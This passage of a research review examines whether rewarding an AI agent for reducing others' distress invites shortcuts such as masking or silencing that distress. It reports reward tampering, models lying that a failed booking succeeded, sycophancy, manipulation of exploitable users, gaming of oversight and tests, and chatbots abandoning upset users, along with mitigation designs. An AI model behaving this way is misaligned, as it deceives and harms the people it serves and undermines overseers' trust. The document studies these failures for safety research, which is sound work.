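*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates the reward a human judge intends from the reward the agent observes, and represents tampering as a function that turns the intended reward into the observed one. MASK would be a function of this kind applied to the Partner's energy. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function, for example by editing its code, from tampering with its input. MASK is the second kind, because the Possessor's formula for its drive would stay intact.

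These arguments concern agents that succeed in maximising reward. *AIXIjs* (2017), a web demonstration of such agents, includes a small grid with a tile that lets the agent replace all its rewards with the largest number the program can handle, about 10 quadrillion. Any agent that maximises reward should head for the tile. It is less clear that ordinary learning algorithms would, because they have to discover the tile and may never learn how much reward it gives.

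### A button that satisfies the agent's needs

The most relevant experiments combine the kind of reward that Yoshida and Man used with an action that resets the agent's needs. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, used the same learning algorithm as Yoshida and Man, proximal policy optimisation, to train agents to find a key in a small grid, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for reaching the goal, the agents earned reward for relieving three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time. In some runs, a seventh action that normally does nothing reset all three needs to zero and gave the agents the reward for relieving them.

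Agents learned to solve the task in 2 of 80 runs with the button and in 71 of the same 80 without it. In a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the button and in all 20 without it.

The result is surprising because constantly pressing the button earned less reward than solving the task. As in the masking example, the total reward from relief can't exceed the initial drive, which here was 0.75. Solving the task earned more than that in all 200 layouts of each task that Metoyer checked. The best policy pressed the button once or twice and still went on to the goal. The agents never learned to do this, and their behaviour stayed close to random. Metoyer attributes the failure to learning, since the reward did not favour abandoning the task.

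The gap of 0.13 between masking and feeding in the masking table could therefore matter, even though it is small. In Metoyer's small test grid, the button was worth only 0.012 to 0.048 more than an honest route, and the agents with a button in the full task still failed. In one comparison, the task reward alone produced 11 successes in 20 runs, and adding a relief signal that the agent could trigger itself with a button reduced this to 1.

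In at least one of the tasks, a penalty of 0.1 per button press restored success in every run, while with a penalty of 0.01 only 3 of 20 runs solved the task. In the terms of the condition, the penalty raises *c*, as the film about shaken babies did for parents. An optimal agent in the smaller grid would have stopped pressing at a penalty of about 0.011, roughly a ninth of the penalty that worked.

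Metoyer's experiments are limited as evidence about empathy because the needs were the agent's own, the worlds were tiny, and one researcher tested one learning algorithm. He registered his predictions in advance and reports that 9 of his 23 hypotheses failed. He also describes earlier cases that point the same way. An agent rewarded for surprise and given control of a television learned its task much more slowly, though it sometimes succeeded. Another agent learned to game a sensor for nearly the maximum reward without ever achieving what the sensor was meant to track.

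### Whether an agent trained without the shortcut stays safe

Evolution presumably shaped the rewards behind human sympathy before anyone could take a pill to stop a complaint. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, simulated that situation on a small scale. He used a search algorithm to find needs whose relief would help agents learn two tasks in a world with no reset button. The search took 1,560 training runs, and the best needs it found also improved learning on a third task that the search had not used.

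Metoyer then trained new agents with the same needs and added the button. The average success rate over training on the key-and-door task fell from 0.829 to 0.136, lower than with no added needs. So a reward that worked well in every world without the shortcut failed once the shortcut was available. By analogy, Yoshida and Man's coupling might reliably produce feeding in thousands of worlds with only EAT and PASS, and still fail for agents that learn in a world with MASK.

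Those agents had the button from the start of their training. An agent that learned to feed its partner before it first encountered the mask might keep doing so, as Turner's argument about reward suggests, at least if its training had already stopped.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) sets up a test of this kind. Agents first learn a task in a safe version of a grid, in one case pushing a box upwards. They then move to a version where a square at the bottom gives an extra 5 points each time they press it, so pushing the box the wrong way earns the highest reward. Some agents continue learning while others keep their existing policy, which lets researchers separate the effect of the new reward from that of continued training.

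An agent that can reason may discover the shortcut without trying it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares such a system to a bear cub that learns good behaviour in return for fish and grows into an adult strong enough to take the fish. A system with no opportunity to tamper during training could later work out where its rewards had come from and reinterpret its goal as getting them from that source. Yoshida and Man's Possessor has no such understanding. In its simplest form, it receives only one or two numbers at each step and chooses between two acts, so its honest feeding is weak evidence of what a more capable agent with the same coupling would do.

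## Language models: overlap training, user feedback and ways out of upsetting conversations

Yoshida and Man's simulated agent could only eat the food or pass it on. A language model can write any sentence a person could, including many that calm people without helping them, so it doesn't need a separate action for soothing. Developers already train these models partly on people's ratings, and a low rating is a distress signal.

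### Training a model to treat "you" and "Bob" alike

Carauleanu and colleagues at the company AE Studio tried to make language models more honest by increasing their self-other overlap. In their test scenario, the model and a burglar called Bob are in a house, and both want to steal the same valuable object. One room holds that object, another holds a cheap one, and only the model knows which is which. Bob asks which room he should try. If the model names the room with the cheap object, the researchers count the answer as deceptive.

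For training, they wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in who is meant. In one, "you" intend to steal the object and have to recommend a room to yourself. In the other, Bob intends to steal it and the model has to recommend a room to Bob. They ran the model on both prompts, recorded the activity at one point in one chosen layer of the network, and calculated

loss = average of (activity for "you" − activity for "Bob")².

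They then adjusted the network to make this number smaller. The formula has no term for honesty. But a thief choosing a room for himself picks the one with the valuable object, so a network that handles Bob's case more like its own should also name that room when it answers Bob.

The table shows the percentage of deceptive answers. Training did not use the "Escape Room" story, in which the model and Bob are looking for a key.

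| Model | Before training | Asked to be honest | After overlap training | Escape Room, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 | 98.8 to 59.2 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100 | 100 | 9.4 | 98.8 to 6.6 |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100 | 100 | 2.7 | 100 to 0.5 |

The effect carried over much better in the larger models. In a story about a treasure hunt, they stopped deceiving Bob altogether, while Mistral still deceived him 99.7% of the time. In an earlier workshop paper, Carauleanu and colleagues compared the model's output probabilities for the two prompts instead of its internal activity, and reported that deception in Mistral fell from 95.2% to 15.9%.

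Too much overlap can make it hard for a model to tell itself from others. If someone asks for a sandwich, for example, the model has to recognize that the person is hungry, not the model. The researchers tested this with a story in which the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, then asked where Bob thought it was. After overlap training, Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time, and CalmeRys did so 95.2% of the time.

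It is less certain that overlap made the models honest. In Gemma, deception fell from 100% to 9.4%, yet the researchers' usual measure of overlap did not change. They found an increase only in a different set of layers. The training may have taught Gemma something narrower, such as naming the room with the valuable object whenever someone asks.

### What a test of avoidance would need

Nobody in the burglar story is suffering, and overlap training adds no reward that falls when someone suffers. It therefore can't show whether a model with a distress-based reward would help people or take shortcuts. More honesty would make one shortcut harder, since a model could not reassure people by saying things it believed were false. But Carauleanu and colleagues mention that self-deception might undermine their method, and it would do so here, because a model that had persuaded itself that someone was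 fine could honestly tell them so.

In their second experiment, a blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal, and a colour-blind red agent followed it. The blue agent earned reward when the red agent was near the false landmark, so it learned to lead the red agent there. When the researchers kept this reward but added an overlap loss, the blue agent went back to behaving much like one that had never been rewarded for deceiving.

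In this experiment, "self" meant that the red agent was out of sight, and "other" meant that it was in view. The loss therefore pushed the blue agent to respond in the same way whether or not it could see the red agent. This prevents the blue agent from tricking a red agent that follows it. But if the red agent had been hurt and needed help, the same training might have taught the blue agent to carry on as though nobody were there.

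A real test would need a model that loses something when its own condition gets worse, because otherwise overlap would have no penalty to carry over. For example, a model in a text game could lose points while its own battery is low, then meet another robot with a low battery. It could spend several turns fetching a charger, leave the room, switch off the other robot's alarm, or reset that robot's display to "full". Researchers could compare models with and without overlap training. Even if the training made a model treat the other robot's battery as its own, it might still reset the display, much as Metoyer's agents pressed a button that satisfied their own needs and rarely reached the goal.

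### Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

Training on users' ratings is the closest current practice to a distress-based reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, makes replies with a thumbs-up more likely and those with a thumbs-down less likely. The researchers repeated the cycle, each time collecting new conversations with the updated model. They used 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

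| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks to a chatbot therapist about, for example, a temptation to take drugs | Support for the temptation | To encourage it and leave out the harm |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To say that the booking had worked, or to put the user off the trip |
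| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Later replies, if the user had tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The ticket example is the most relevant to shortcuts. The tool always failed, so the model, like a parent whose baby cries whatever anyone does, could not meet the need, and admitting the failure tended to earn a thumbs-down. Saying that the booking had worked fixed only appearances, but the user could not see the error and was satisfied for the moment. Asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather is closer to silencing the signal, since someone who has given up the trip has no reason to complain about the ticket.

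These habits appeared within a few rounds of training, although the earlier calculation about the man and his flatmate suggested that a learner starting out honest would be slow to adopt a shortcut it rarely tried. Williams and colleagues were also surprised by the speed, because their method found new behaviour only through random variation in the model's replies. They suggest that the method was good at picking out small differences that earned slightly better ratings, such as slightly softer warnings. A model can therefore move from honest advice to encouragement in small steps, without first having to produce the full shortcut by chance.

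### Treating a few users differently

Few people who talk to a therapist about drugs want to hear that drugs are a good idea, so in a further experiment the researchers made only some of the simulated users easy to exploit. The background information implied that these users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and described the rest as independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes and gave the other 98% suitable advice.

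An example with invented numbers shows why ratings reward this. Suppose 2% of users are exploitable and give 1 point for encouragement and 0 for honest advice, while everyone else does the reverse. A model that is honest with everyone averages 0.98, and one that encourages everyone averages 0.02. A model that can tell the two kinds of user apart and gives each the response they prefer averages 1. The extra 0.02 comes entirely from the people most likely to be hurt, yet it was enough for training to produce this behavior.

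The behaviour was hard to detect. With 2% of users exploitable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on public tests of toxicity and sycophancy (flattering people or agreeing with them to please them). In the booking task, filtering out harmful conversations before training stopped the model from lying about tickets, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

They then asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing, even when that required misreading the user's situation. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL stands for reinforcement learning). It resembles the motivated reasoning that Byrnes expects of people with a suffering friend, but those people are trying to get rid of an unpleasant feeling. Training on user approval is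 enough to explain what the model learned, without any such feeling. The model never encountered the user's rating during a conversation, and the training procedure only used it afterwards to adjust the network.

The main weakness of the study is that all the users were language models prompted to rate replies in certain ways. The researchers admit that the setting with risky advice was unrealistic. Real people may see through flattery more often, or punish it later. But the result does not depend on many users being gullible. Wen and colleagues (2024) also found, with human evaluators, that training on approval can lead models to mislead the people who judge their factual answers and computer code. Those evaluators were paid to check the answers, which a user in a crisis is unlikely to do.

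### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Six months later, a commercial model showed a milder version of the same problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

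OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked good separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse.

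The effect of adding a signal can be sudden. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an honest reply to a worried user scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of *u* and the main signal a weight of 1 − *u*, the totals are

honest: 0.9 − 0.4*u*

flattering: 0.6 + 0.3*u*.

Honest replies score higher than flattery as long as the weight *u* is below about 0.43. A developer could raise *u* from 0.1 to 0.4 and still favour honest replies, but a small further increase would favour flattery.

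OpenAI's checks before the release included tests on a small group of users, which measured ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and how much people used the model. These users seemed to like it, but the tests were unlikely to reveal the flattery because they relied on almost the same evidence that had rewarded it. No test used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

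The episode is good evidence that rewarding approval can affect what a deployed model says to people in distress, but weaker evidence of how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with the same update trained without the ratings. In its first post on the episode, which a user copied to OpenAI's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company more generally blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

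Some of GPT-4o's behaviour also fits a reward for user approval better than a reward for relieving users' distress. A model rewarded for removing signs of distress should try to calm an angry person, but GPT-4o sometimes made people angrier, presumably because angry people like to hear that they are right. A model rewarded for making users sound calmer might have learned to tell an angry man that his quarrel with his brother was not worth worrying about, whether or not it was.

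### Models that can end a conversation

None of the models trained on ratings could leave a conversation. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) gave language models a way out, as Batson did for the women watching Elaine, to find out when the models would use it. They tried three versions. The model could use a software tool that ended the conversation, write a particular phrase, or answer a question, inserted after each exchange, about whether it wanted to continue.

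Ensign and colleagues took real conversations between people and chatbots and asked three other models to reply to every message from the user. These models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the kind of exit. The higher figures are probably exaggerated, because the inserted question produced false exits about 22% of the time and models were up to four times as likely to leave when the earlier replies came from a different model. After allowing for both, they estimate a range of 0.06% to 7%.

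They then looked at 8,319 conversations that Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had left. Many of the reasons had nothing to do with suffering. The models left conversations about sex, requests for help with crime, and abuse, and sometimes left when a user asked them to play a role. One user had apparently written hundreds of stories about fish dying from farts, and models left those too.

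But models also left emotionally intense conversations, sometimes after a message in capital letters, a worry about mental health or a complaint about writer's block. Qwen's stated reason was that it found such an emotional topic difficult to handle. Ensign and colleagues call this "overbail" and think developers should not encourage it. A chatbot that ends a conversation with a worried person is avoiding that person's distress, whatever the cause.

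Models might leave upsetting conversations for reasons other than distress. The researchers warn that a model's explanations of its own behaviour are unreliable. Models learn from human writing, in which people often say they can't deal with something and leave. Developers also train chatbots to be careful with mental health, and a model might carry that caution too far. Qwen sometimes left after a user had correctly pointed out its mistake, and wrote that it had lost faith in its ability to give accurate information. Cameron and colleagues found that people avoid empathy partly because they think they are bad at it. A model could leave an emotional conversation for a similar reason, without finding the other person's misery unpleasant.

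Nobody had trained these models to leave, so they had not learned that leaving brings relief. Their exits therefore differ from the habit that shard theory would predict in a carer who keeps shutting the door. But they suggest that a model may have some tendency to leave emotional conversations before any training on distress begins. If that training rewarded leaving, the model would soon try it, and the reward could then reinforce it.

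Leaving also differs from refusing a request. In up to 13% of the real conversations, a model left although it would have answered. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, made Qwen models refuse less but leave more. On the researchers' own test prompts, jailbroken models left without refusing in up to 34% of cases, compared with 0 to 2% without a jailbreak. However, 1,460 of the 1,630 prompts were requests for help with something harmful, and all were single messages, so the test provides little evidence about how a model treats someone who remains upset for an hour.

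### Exits that developers chose to build

Some developers have deliberately let their chatbots end conversations. Instructions for Microsoft's Bing Chat, quoted by Ensign and colleagues, told it to stop responding and end the conversation when there was confrontation, stress or tension with the user. The developer probably wanted to keep the chatbot from saying something embarrassing. Users complained that it ended conversations too often.

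In August 2025, Anthropic let two of its models end conversations in its chat apps (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). It did so mainly to protect the models' welfare, in case they have any. In earlier tests, Claude Opus 4 had avoided harmful tasks, shown what Anthropic calls "apparent distress" when users kept asking for harmful content, and tended to end such conversations when it could. Anthropic says it remains highly uncertain whether the models have moral status.

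The rules for this exit reduce the risk to people who need help. Claude may end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect it have failed, or when the user asks. It must not do so when someone may be about to harm themselves or others. Users can start a new conversation immediately after one ends. If Claude follows these rules, it should never end a conversation because a polite user is unhappy.

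"Apparent distress" describes how the model behaved, and that behaviour could have more than one cause. Anthropic trains its models to refuse harmful requests, and the model may have learned to write like a person refusing them, who would sound upset. Even if there were some kind of feeling behind the words, it would not necessarily be empathic distress. Claude tended to end conversations with users who wanted, for example, sexual content about children. A person might leave such a conversation out of disgust or on principle, and would not be abandoning anyone who needed help.

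### What emotion looks like inside a model

Interpretability research examines a network's internal activity, so it can study emotions in a model without relying on what the model writes about itself. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write stories about characters who felt each one. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories about each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. The result is an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity that represents an emotion such as "desperate" or "calm".

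They then looked for these patterns in conversations. In eight test messages, the user's emotion differed from the one a good reply should show. One user, for example, was unconcerned about chest pains that had lasted for weeks, and another was angry about a useless answer. The emotion patterns at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly with those just before the model's reply (0.11), but the patterns just before the reply predicted its emotional tone (0.87). A pattern for "loving" rose just before the reply in all eight cases.

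Emotional contagion would look different, because the model would carry the user's fear or anger into its own reply. Empathy requires keeping the user's emotion separate from one's own, but that separation is not enough, and the "loving" pattern may only reflect training to reply warmly.

Sonnet 4.5 also raised concerns in these tests instead of only soothing users. It told the user with chest pains that it needed to be direct about getting proper care, and it expressed concern to someone who had put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. The tests covered only the first few words of replies to eight messages that researchers wrote, so they can't show how often newer models give false reassurance. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that they could change how often Sonnet 4.5 was sycophantic, so the model still had this fault to some degree a few months after OpenAI withdrew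 its update.

One test separated the user's feelings from the user's condition. In both versions of the message, the user says that they feel really great, that a dose of Tylenol (paracetamol) has taken away all their pain, and that they would like some more. The dose is a normal 1,000 milligrams in one version and a dangerous 8,000 in the other. A pattern for "terrified" was much stronger in the model's later layers when the dose was dangerous, so the pattern reflected the danger to the user even though nothing in the message expressed distress.

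Sonnet 4.5 therefore already seems to have some information about a person's need that the distress signal leaves out. Having that information doesn't mean it will use it to help, as was also true of Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents.

### Changing the emotion to see what follows

Sofroniew and colleagues also strengthened some of these patterns artificially, a technique called steering. They had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" pattern to an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. They report that the patterns also affect how often the model flatters people, attempts blackmail in tests, or games its reward. The emotion patterns therefore help cause the behaviour.

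In principle, then, a pattern such as "desperate" or "afraid" might make a model more likely to end a conversation or to say whatever would finish it quickest. No steering result reported so far shows that this happens in response to a user's suffering. The preferences concerned descriptions of activities, and the model was not choosing between staying with an unhappy person and leaving. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their findings do not imply that the model feels anything.

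Other teams have steered emotions in other models. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, report that the effects on reasoning, safety and multi-step tasks do not simply increase with the strength of the emotion, and that some emotions make models both more capable and safer. They see a parallel with psychological theories of human performance. A curve in a model's performance can also have a more ordinary cause, so it may not be comparable to the inverted U that Ben-Ami Bartal's team proposed for rats.

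Steering can make a model's writing incoherent. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who did not know which texts came from which condition agreed that steering between joy and anger changed the emotional tone as intended. The joyful text stayed fluent, but the angry text became garbled swearing. If a model steered towards fear stopped helping someone, researchers would have to check that it could still write a sensible reply before interpreting this as avoidance.

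The size of a steering effect is also hard to interpret. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) tested nine versions of small models, and all responded in the expected direction. But adding "calm" changed the measured pattern by 17 units in one model and by 2,733 in another. Most of the variation between models came from differences in the general shape of their internal activity, not from how strongly they represented emotion.

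An observer's distress usually lasts. A man who hears his flatmate weeping on Monday dreads Tuesday evening, so he goes out. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting state of this kind in Sonnet 4.5. Its emotion patterns mostly concerned the phrase it was reading or about to write. The model could still respond to an hour of someone's despair as a person with a lasting mood would, because it has access to the whole conversation at every step. A new conversation would start without that text unless the developer had given the model a memory.

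## Training designs meant to remove the shortcuts, and how to test them

A larger penalty for others' distress does not stop an agent from taking a shortcut that brings the distress signal to zero. Designers would have to change what the reward measures, who supplies it or when it is given. Researchers have proposed several such changes, mostly to stop agents from tampering with their rewards in general. No published experiment seems to have tested them on an agent that could either help a suffering partner or hide the partner's suffering, so the evidence comes from shopping chatbots, loan decisions and small simulated worlds.

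### Rewarding an estimate of the need

Rewarding the household robot for its best estimate of the baby's need, and not for a quiet microphone, would stop it from gaining by moving out of range. Whether it could still gain by silencing the baby depends on what the estimator takes into account. With invented numbers, say that a baby is hungry four hours after a feed with a probability of 0.8, that a hungry baby is quiet 10% of the time, and that a fed baby is quiet 70% of the time. If the robot hears silence, the probability of hunger falls to

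(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.36.

But if the robot has just given the baby a sedative that would quiet any baby, the silence is not evidence, and a good estimator keeps the probability at 0.8. An estimator that ignores the sedative lowers it to 0.36, and the robot earns reward for the drop.

An accurate estimator also gives the robot no reason to avoid checking on the baby. If the robot looks in, its estimate may rise or fall, but the expected change is zero. So it can't expect to improve its reward by staying ignorant, and by looking it may find out that the baby needs feeding.

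Real estimators make mistakes, and training favours acts that exploit those mistakes. Making a person seem better without helping them is the hardest shortcut to remove this way, because what people say about how they are is usually good evidence. If a chatbot tells a man that a changing mole is harmless, he calms down and says he feels fine. Everything the chatbot can observe about him improves, though the mole may still be cancerous.

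One design collects feedback only after people learn the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping chatbots on feedback that simulated customers gave either straight after the conversation or after learning how the purchase turned out. Another language model simulated the outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation need not be accurate as long as it does not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, because the chatbot then gains nothing by raising false hopes.

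The trained chatbots were tested on 200 people, who had to find a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Feedback used in training | Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | Rating after learning the outcome | True score | Share who regretted the purchase |
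|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. Immediate ratings, like those OpenAI relied on before the GPT-4o update, would not have shown the difference. The result is encouraging for needs that someone can check, such as whether a ticket exists or a television has 8K resolution, because nothing the chatbot says changes those facts. But a chatbot can affect how a lonely person feels a month later in many ways besides helping.

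### Feedback that the agent's act cannot change

Another approach leaves the person's signal in place but prevents an action from improving its own rating. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studied agents that collected apples in a simulated 3D world. The world stored each agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. An ordinary agent tampered with its feedback in 78% of episodes and collected very few apples.

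In decoupled approval, the agent draws two acts from the same policy at each step. It carries out one and asks its supervisor to rate the other, and training changes only the probability of the act it asked about. Suppose a supervisor rates feeding a partner at 1 and masking the partner's hunger at 0, but masking adds 5 to any rating the agent receives. An ordinary agent gets 5 for masking and 1 for feeding. A decoupled agent that carries out each act half the time gets an average of 3.5 when it asks about feeding and 2.5 when it asks about masking. Masking raises both averages by 2.5, so feeding still scores 1 higher.

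In the apple world, agents that learned from approval of the actions they took tampered in 18% of episodes with one learning algorithm and 26% with another. Decoupling reduced these rates to 6% and 12%. An agent that could not reach its feedback was also counted as tampering in 6% of episodes, so the better decoupled agent did about as well as possible.

The mathematical guarantee assumes that tampering shifts the ratings of all acts equally. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise only their own ratings. False reassurance may well be one of these. If a chatbot persuades a worried woman that a good friend would tell her not to worry, it raises her opinion of reassurance but not of advice to see a doctor.

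Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address plans that take several steps. An ordinary agent learns to value an early step for the reward that later steps bring, and might therefore learn to persuade parents to switch off their baby monitor on Monday so that nobody complains on Tuesday. MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The overseer judges without seeing what actually happened. The agent then has no reason to get the monitor switched off unless the overseer thinks that is a good idea.

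In one test, a language model reviewing loan applications had to rewrite each one without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, but the MONA model did not. In another test, models wrote computer code and the tests for checking it. MONA models scored lower on their own tests but wrote better code.

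MONA doesn't stop tricks that take one step, such as telling someone that everything will be fine. Shortening the horizon doesn't help with Yoshida and Man's food-sharing agent either, because masking and feeding both give it an immediate reward of 1.47. The overseer would have to be able to tell masking from feeding, and the agent would have a reason to mislead the overseer about the difference.

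MONA's designers and Liang's group disagree about whether evaluators should see outcomes before judging. When MONA's designers based approval on what a fixed copy of the loan model went on to decide, the trained model learned to influence the copy through its summaries and the cheating returned, so they recommend judging before the outcome. Liang's results favour judging afterwards, but the chatbot in that study could not change the television. The safer choice probably depends on how easily the agent can fake the outcome, so a later check seems more useful for an unpaid bill than for someone's mood.

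Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined what happens when the overseer is a trained model. On a small grid, an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the data that MONA's designers released, agents cheated in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training. Under MONA they never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best trained overseer, the agent also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

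An agent that can hardly do the task has few chances to cheat, so the absence of cheating here is weak evidence of safety. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. Longer training might have made the agent competent or led it to cheat. For now, MONA's strongest results rely on an overseer who judges much better than a person can judge a stranger's troubles.

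### Penalising influence on what people show

A designer could also penalise the agent for changing what people say or show. For the man with the weeping flatmate, this could mean subtracting 1 from his total for each point by which he lowers the flatmate's visible distress. Helping then falls from −12 to −20 and silencing from −2 to −10, because both bring the distress from 8 to 0. Looking away stays at −3 because it doesn't change the flatmate's behaviour, so the penalty makes helping less attractive without discouraging the easiest way to avoid it.

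A more selective penalty would apply only when a detector recognises tampering. Uesato and colleagues trained such a detector, and it caught all the tampering by an agent it had not seen before. They then trained a new agent with a penalty for being detected. The agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes, no less often than agents without the penalty. When Williams and colleagues filtered harmful conversations out of a chatbot's training, the chatbot also learned a subtler way to deal with the tickets it could not book.

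In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose removing an agent's incentive to influence people instead of penalising the influence. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and its proper state is hard to specify, as with a person's political beliefs. Their method calculates the agent's reward as though the delicate part had developed without the agent's interference.

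In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent trained with the new method takes the long path, because its reward is calculated as if the person were still standing there. But if the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short path and gets the 10, and nothing in its reward would lead it to pull the person out.

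This matters for distress, because help also changes what people show. If the designer treats the baby's crying as delicate, the robot's reward assumes that the crying will continue whatever it does, so it has no reason to feed the baby. The designer has to block only the influence that bypasses the need. Write the apparent distress as

*d* = *n* − *m*,

where *n* is the need and *m* is the amount that the robot has masked. Calculating the reward with *m* set to 0 gives −*n*, which rewards feeding and not sedation. But the designer then has to know how much of the quiet came from the sedative, which is the same knowledge that a good estimator of the baby's need requires.

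Removing an incentive doesn't remove side effects either. The three researchers simulated a system that recommended articles to ten types of user, who came to like whatever topics it showed them. Their method slowed this drift in tastes but didn't stop it, and lost little accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Similarly, a chatbot with no incentive to discourage complaints might still discourage them by being brisk.

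It may be impossible to write a rule that forbids only bad influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers people whose preferences an AI system can change, so the same event may be good by their old preferences and bad by their new ones. It compares eight ways to define an aligned system and finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. For example, a chatbot that avoided influencing smokers could not tell them about lung cancer.

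### Rewarding the other's good

A reward modelled on compassion would rise with the partner's wellbeing, whereas a reward for the absence of distress would also be high if the partner were unconscious or dead. In the version of Yoshida and Man's game with a penalty at every step, the total reward was about −14 for letting the Partner starve in plain view and about −17 for feeding it forever. A bonus of more than about 0.033 for each step that the Partner lived would give feeding the higher total.

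The agent would still do better by masking the Partner than by feeding it until the bonus passed about 0.17. Masking the Partner and feeding it just often enough to keep it alive would beat feeding it without masking, whatever the size of the bonus. Survival is only a small part of the Partner's welfare, and the agent would provide only what the designer rewarded.

If the measure is good enough, this design removes the reward for all three shortcuts, since none of them makes the person better off. It also gives the agent a reason to look for people in need and to disappoint them when necessary, for instance by refusing more Tylenol to someone who feels wonderful after a dangerous dose. No experiment has yet shown that a trained agent learns to behave this way. Bussmann's robot, which spared the cat because it counted the cat's future as valuable, comes close.

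Such an agent might be paternalistic. If it wants people to be well and thinks it knows how, it might hide a man's cigarettes or read his daughter's messages. Secretly giving someone an anti-depressant, the case that worried Byrnes, would count as a success if the designer measured the person's good by mood. Requiring consent before the agent acts would reward it for obtaining consent, which it could do by misleading people or wearing them down.

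The other objection concerns measurement. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt point out that some human states have no clear ethical ranking, and that it may be wrong to write one down even where it exists. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each shopper a requirement and defining success as meeting it. Something similar could work for hunger, physical pain and lost luggage. It is much harder to say what would be good for a grieving widow, and an agent that guesses may push her towards a kind of recovery she doesn't want.

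### An easy-escape test for artificial agents

Researchers could use Batson's easy-escape design on an agent, and could also vary the difficulty of each shortcut separately.

In the text game suggested earlier, the agent can fetch a charger for a robot with a low battery, leave the room, switch off the robot's alarm, or reset its display to "full". Researchers would set how many turns each action takes. A short and a long version of each would give 16 combinations.

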